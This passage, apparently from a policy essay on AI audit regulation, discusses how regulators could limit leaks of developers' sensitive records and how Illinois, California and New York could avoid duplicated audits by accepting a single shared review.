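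Regulators can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping fewer sensitive records. They could read the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions and the fingerprints of the files. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see certain material, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The system could make mistakes, so someone would need to compare a sample of its summaries with the originals. Some risk of leaks would remain, but developers already accept a similar risk when they share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms they hire to attack their systems.

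If each state required its own review, the duplication could waste scarce assessors' time. Only Illinois requires an audit now, and the main overlap is in paperwork, such as separate incident reports with different deadlines. If California and New York add their own requirements, the three states could agree to accept a single review, and each attorney general could still enforce the results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's office may share incident reports with other governmental entities, and the states could build on that. Illinois already accepts an equivalent federal regime in place of its own, and it could also accept another state's audit by amending one section of its law.
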